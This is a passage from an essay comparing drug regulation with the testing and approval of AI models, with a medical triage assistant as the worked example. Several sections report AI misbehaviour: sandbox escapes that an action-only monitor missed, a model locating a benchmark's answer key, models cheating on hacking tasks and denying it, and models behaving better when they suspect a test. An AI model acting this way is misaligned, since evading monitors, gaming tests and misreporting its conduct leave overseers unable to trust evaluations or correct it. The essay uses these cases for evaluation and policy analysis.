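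Endpoints are harder to carry over. Doctors can agree to count the emergencies that a triage assistant misses, even if they first have to argue about how to define one. Some dangers of general-purpose models also have clear endpoints, since a model either gets into a protected network or doesn't. But there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would deceive its developer, and METR's estimates of the speed-up in Anthropic's research depended heavily on its assumptions.

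Comparison groups work well wherever people use the system. A hospital could offer an AI triage assistant to some patients at random and compare them with patients who got the usual telephone advice. Software has an advantage over drugs because a tester can put the same question to the old version and the new one. But these experiments can't measure a danger to society as a whole, such as a model that helps criminals attack power grids everywhere, because there would be no unaffected group to compare.

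### Raw data, approval and reports of harm

Reviewers of AI systems could in principle see more than the FDA's statisticians do, because a computer can record every message and action in a test, and the reviewer can often run the test again. The obstacles are patients' privacy and developers' trade secrets. The FDA has a right to drug companies' data even when they contain trade secrets, and it reviews them in confidence. Outside reviewers of frontier models mostly lack such a right.

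Data may not be enough, either. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people. He said an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none.

Many medical AI products already need approval before they can be sold. For a frontier model, approval before sale may come too late, because the developer may already have used the model internally for months. People have long disagreed about whether governments should require it anyway.

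Reports of harm matter even more for general-purpose models than for drugs, because nobody can test all the models' uses beforehand. But if a patient dies after a model gives advice, the developer may never learn of the death, and the hospital may not know which version of the model was used. AI laws could copy the drug rule that a report is not an admission of fault.

Somebody also has to notice the harm. Developers use monitoring programs to watch AI agents at work, but UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute expected, according to the technical report behind the warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

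凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on this research, describes a test in which models tried to escape a sandbox while a monitor checked only their actions. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped the weakest sandbox unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

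### Products that change after approval

An AI product can change every month, whereas a drug's active ingredient stays the same for decades. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to expire automatically when an assumption no longer holds.

The FDA has a partial solution for AI medical devices that change after authorisation, called a predetermined change control plan. A company can include one when it applies to sell a device. The FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, asks the company to describe the planned changes, set out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol.

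For example, the maker of software that finds bleeding in brain scans might plan to retrain it every six months on scans from new hospitals. The maker would release a new version only if it missed no more bleeds than the old one on a fixed set of scans. The FDA would judge this rule once instead of every update.

Such a plan covers only changes that the company can describe in advance and that keep the device's intended use the same. A frontier developer cannot describe what its next model will be able to do. An integrator has a different problem, because the developer decides when to change the model that the integrator's product runs on. The firm that makes the triage assistant could still promise to stay on one version, test any replacement on the same 2,000 patient messages and switch only if the replacement misses no more emergencies than the old version did. But the developer might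 retire the old version before any replacement had passed, so the firm would also need a contract that guarantees enough notice.

### Tests that may not measure what they claim

Regulators accept reduced blood pressure as an endpoint for some drugs because long trials have shown that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes. Few AI test scores have this kind of support. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, for example, models' exam scores did not predict how well members of the public would do with the models' help.

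A model can also get a good score in the wrong way. When Claude Opus 4.6 took BrowseComp, a test of web research, it noticed that the questions were oddly specific, guessed which test it was taking, found the answer key and used it (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026, *The Evaluation Differential*). Constantin reports that most of the five models that the British institute caught cheating on hacking tasks would not admit it when asked.

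Even the form of a user's message can change a test result. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite British research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Measured sycophancy differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the message was a question.

Secret test questions help, but they don't solve the problem. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which six AI developers train their models towards whatever the benchmarks reward. Making the benchmarks private brought most scores closer to customers' satisfaction but moved a few further away. The simulation uses invented quantities, and Dave and colleagues offer it as a source of hypotheses, not a forecast.

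Researchers could check a test's validity much as they check a medical endpoint, by recording several products' scores, counting the failures in real use and seeing whether the scores had predicted them. A group of hospitals could probably do this for triage products within a few years. The method can't be used for catastrophes, because there are no past cases to count.

### When a model recognises the test

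Being in a trial doesn't change a drug's chemistry, but it may change how patients and doctors behave, which is one reason for blinding. An AI model, however, may itself respond differently if it recognises a test. According to 凤凰网, the British institute tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, and in 96% of the runs of one test the model considered whether it was being evaluated.

If a model suspects it is being tested, a pass can be much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose an unsafe model misbehaves in 1% of runs and a safe one never does. If the unsafe model never suspects a test, it has only a 0.7% chance of getting through 500 runs without misbehaving. A clean record is then about 150 times as likely from the safe model, and would raise a regulator's confidence in the model's safety from 80% to 99.8%.

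Now suppose the unsafe model behaves perfectly in the 96% of runs in which it considers that it may be in a test. Only the other 20 of the 500 runs can reveal that it is unsafe, so it has an 82% chance of a clean record. The likelihood ratio falls from about 150 to 1.2, and the same record raises the regulator's confidence from 80% to just 83%.

That is a worst case, not an estimate for Mythos 5.2. A model that considers the question may decide that the situation is real, or may behave the same either way. There is good evidence that models can recognise tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Their AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5, and the newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did best. The evidence on what models do with this ability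 is mixed:

- On an online forum, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut in 34% of runs of one tempting task. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions mentioned a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the previous version it hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls these results very tentative.
- In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. But suspicion did not appear to influence outcomes systematically. In one episode, the model decided that the tester probably wanted it to carry out a hazardous task, and did so.
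- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the right or wrong purpose of the test shifted its results substantially in opposite directions.
- *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested had at most small effects on its answers.

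A test can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that some conclusions still hold. A model that breaks into a network during a test is able to do so, whatever it believed at the time. The test is much weaker evidence that the model will rarely misbehave in use. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, below a limit of 10%. If scheming is 20 percentage points more common in real use, the true rate is 25%. Adding more runs of the same test would not reveal the gap.

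Developers could measure this gap and publish it. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 found that awareness of being tested influenced a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company hardly estimates whether this made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how much to discount the results.

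The tester's identity may matter as well. The research group Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. Its leader, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko that the effects were small on average, but that models answered more cautiously when the person appeared to work at an AI laboratory. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. The evaluation organisation Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to hide such awareness better.

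Chiodo recommends sampling a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that this cannot reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, so testers need samples of real use as well as tests before release.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Even a model that never recognised a test would need a very long one to show that serious failures are rare. If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

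(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small.

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 in total if one fails. If a doctor took five minutes to write and label each patient message, 30,000 messages would take 2,500 hours. A triage assistant that failed once in 10,000 conversations would still fail 100 times a year if it handled a million conversations a year.

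The trials must also be independent. A tester who rewords 300 cases a hundred times each has 30,000 messages but may have little more evidence than the original 300 cases. In the worst case described above, where only 4% of runs can reveal bad behaviour, the tester would need 750,000 runs.

The calculation also assumes that the test resembles real use. Suppose 5% of real patients write in a way that the test didn't cover, such as mixing two languages, and the assistant fails 1% of them. The overall failure rate would then be at least 1 in 2,000, five times the limit that the test seemed to establish.

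The share of random attempts that fail is almost meaningless when someone is attacking the system, because attackers look for messages that work. Even if they sent messages at random, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, a program that sent 30,000 would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker could then reuse whatever worked and share it with others. For deliberate misuse, it is more informative to report how much time, money and skill a good attacker needed to find a weakness.

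### Should frontier models need approval before release?

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine for throat infections after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. It contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year, Congress required companies to show evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress also gave the FDA power over trials of effectiveness. *Certified Safe* (2024) compares AI with drugs before these laws, because AI developers largely decided for themselves what to test. It argues for approval regulation, under which a company may release a product only after a regulator accepts experiments that show it is safe.

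The proposal follows the certification of new aircraft more closely than that of drugs:

1. A developer that plans to train a model above a certain computing threshold asks for permission, giving a timetable, the abilities it expects and its security measures.
2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release and the developer plans an experiment for each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments, and the regulator verifies them and checks the results against the requirements.
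4. If the model passes, the regulator specifies how the developer may release it and which safety measures must continue.

The power to refuse permission to train a model resembles the FDA's power to stop a drug trial before any volunteer takes the drug. *Certified Safe* gives several reasons to think the scheme could work. Only a few companies can afford to train such models, so the regulator would have few to examine. Developers follow similar steps, which would give the regulator natural points to check their work. The regulator would also learn things that only the companies know now.

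In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell doubted that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier models. They saw four problems. A regulator would struggle to define the product, since others can modify a model or build it into something else. Experts did not know enough about the possible harms to estimate their probabilities. The harms could spread beyond the people who chose to use the model. Responsibility would be divided among the many companies that train, adapt and deploy it. Carpenter and Ezell did not rule out approval, because they thought better tests and experience with other kinds of regulation might overcome some of these problems.

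*Certified Safe* concedes some of this. The challenges it lists include writing a complete set of requirements, designing reliable experiments to test them, and catching developers that use a model internally without permission. The lack of reliable experiments seems the most serious problem. Without valid tests, a regulator would have to approve models on weak evidence or refuse nearly all of them.

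Events since 2024 have strengthened both sides. The danger from hacking is now much less uncertain, so a regulator could write a requirement about it. But models have become better at recognising tests, which makes any single decision before release less reliable.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites evidence that an earlier Anthropic model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. This happened most often in the scenarios most relevant to loss of control, such as resisting shutdown. The institute concludes that pre-release tests cannot be the main means of control, and would put more weight on gradual release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. This approach partly answers Carpenter and Ezell, because a regulator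 that can withdraw permission later does not need to foresee every harm at the start.

Approval in stages therefore looks more promising than a single certificate of safety. A regulator could set requirements for dangers it can measure, such as hacking, and allow wider release as evidence from real use accumulates. It should not claim to certify that a model has no hidden aims, because no existing test can show that. Developers may need approval even without such a system, as Anthropic found when it had to withdraw two models in June 2026.

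### Dividing the tests of the triage assistant

The triage assistant is easier to regulate than the model inside it, because it has a stated use, known patients and errors that doctors can count. Its tests could be divided like this:

| Test | Who should run it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities and known faults of the underlying model | The laboratory, with an outsider repeating part of the work | The laboratory has every version of the model but gains from a clean result |
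| Missed emergencies and false alarms in the finished assistant | The software firm, under a protocol filed in advance | The firm controls the instructions and can repair faults |
| The same test with secret patient messages | An outside assessor | The firm cannot adjust its product to messages it has never seen |
| Hidden instructions and leaks of patient records | The software firm, then outside attackers | The firm knows the connections to other systems, but outsiders may try attacks it did not think of |
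| Whether patients understand and follow the advice | Outside researchers, at the firm's expense | The firm might choose easy cases or unusually patient users |
| A silent trial on local patients | The hospital | Only the hospital can learn what happened to them |
| Repeat tests after a change of model | The software firm, then a shorter check by the hospital | The firm learns of the change first, but local results may differ |
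| Harm after launch | The hospital reports, the firm investigates and a regulator collects the reports | One hospital sees too few cases to notice a rare fault |

The software firm should pay for most pre-sale tests, as drug companies do, but it should not choose the outside assessor or write the secret messages. The laboratory should have to tell the firm about faults that matter for medical use.

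During the silent trial, patients would still receive the hospital's usual advice. If 2% of 5,000 patients had a real emergency, the hospital would have 100 emergencies to study. If the assistant missed five of them, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. A trial of this size could identify a very bad assistant but could not distinguish a good one from a mediocre one.

If fifty hospitals pooled such results, they would have 5,000 emergencies, and the same 5% rate would have a margin of error of less than one percentage point. They would have to use the same definition of an emergency and record which version of the assistant each patient saw. A regulator is best placed to require both. Each hospital should also decide before its trial how many missed emergencies would make it reject the assistant.
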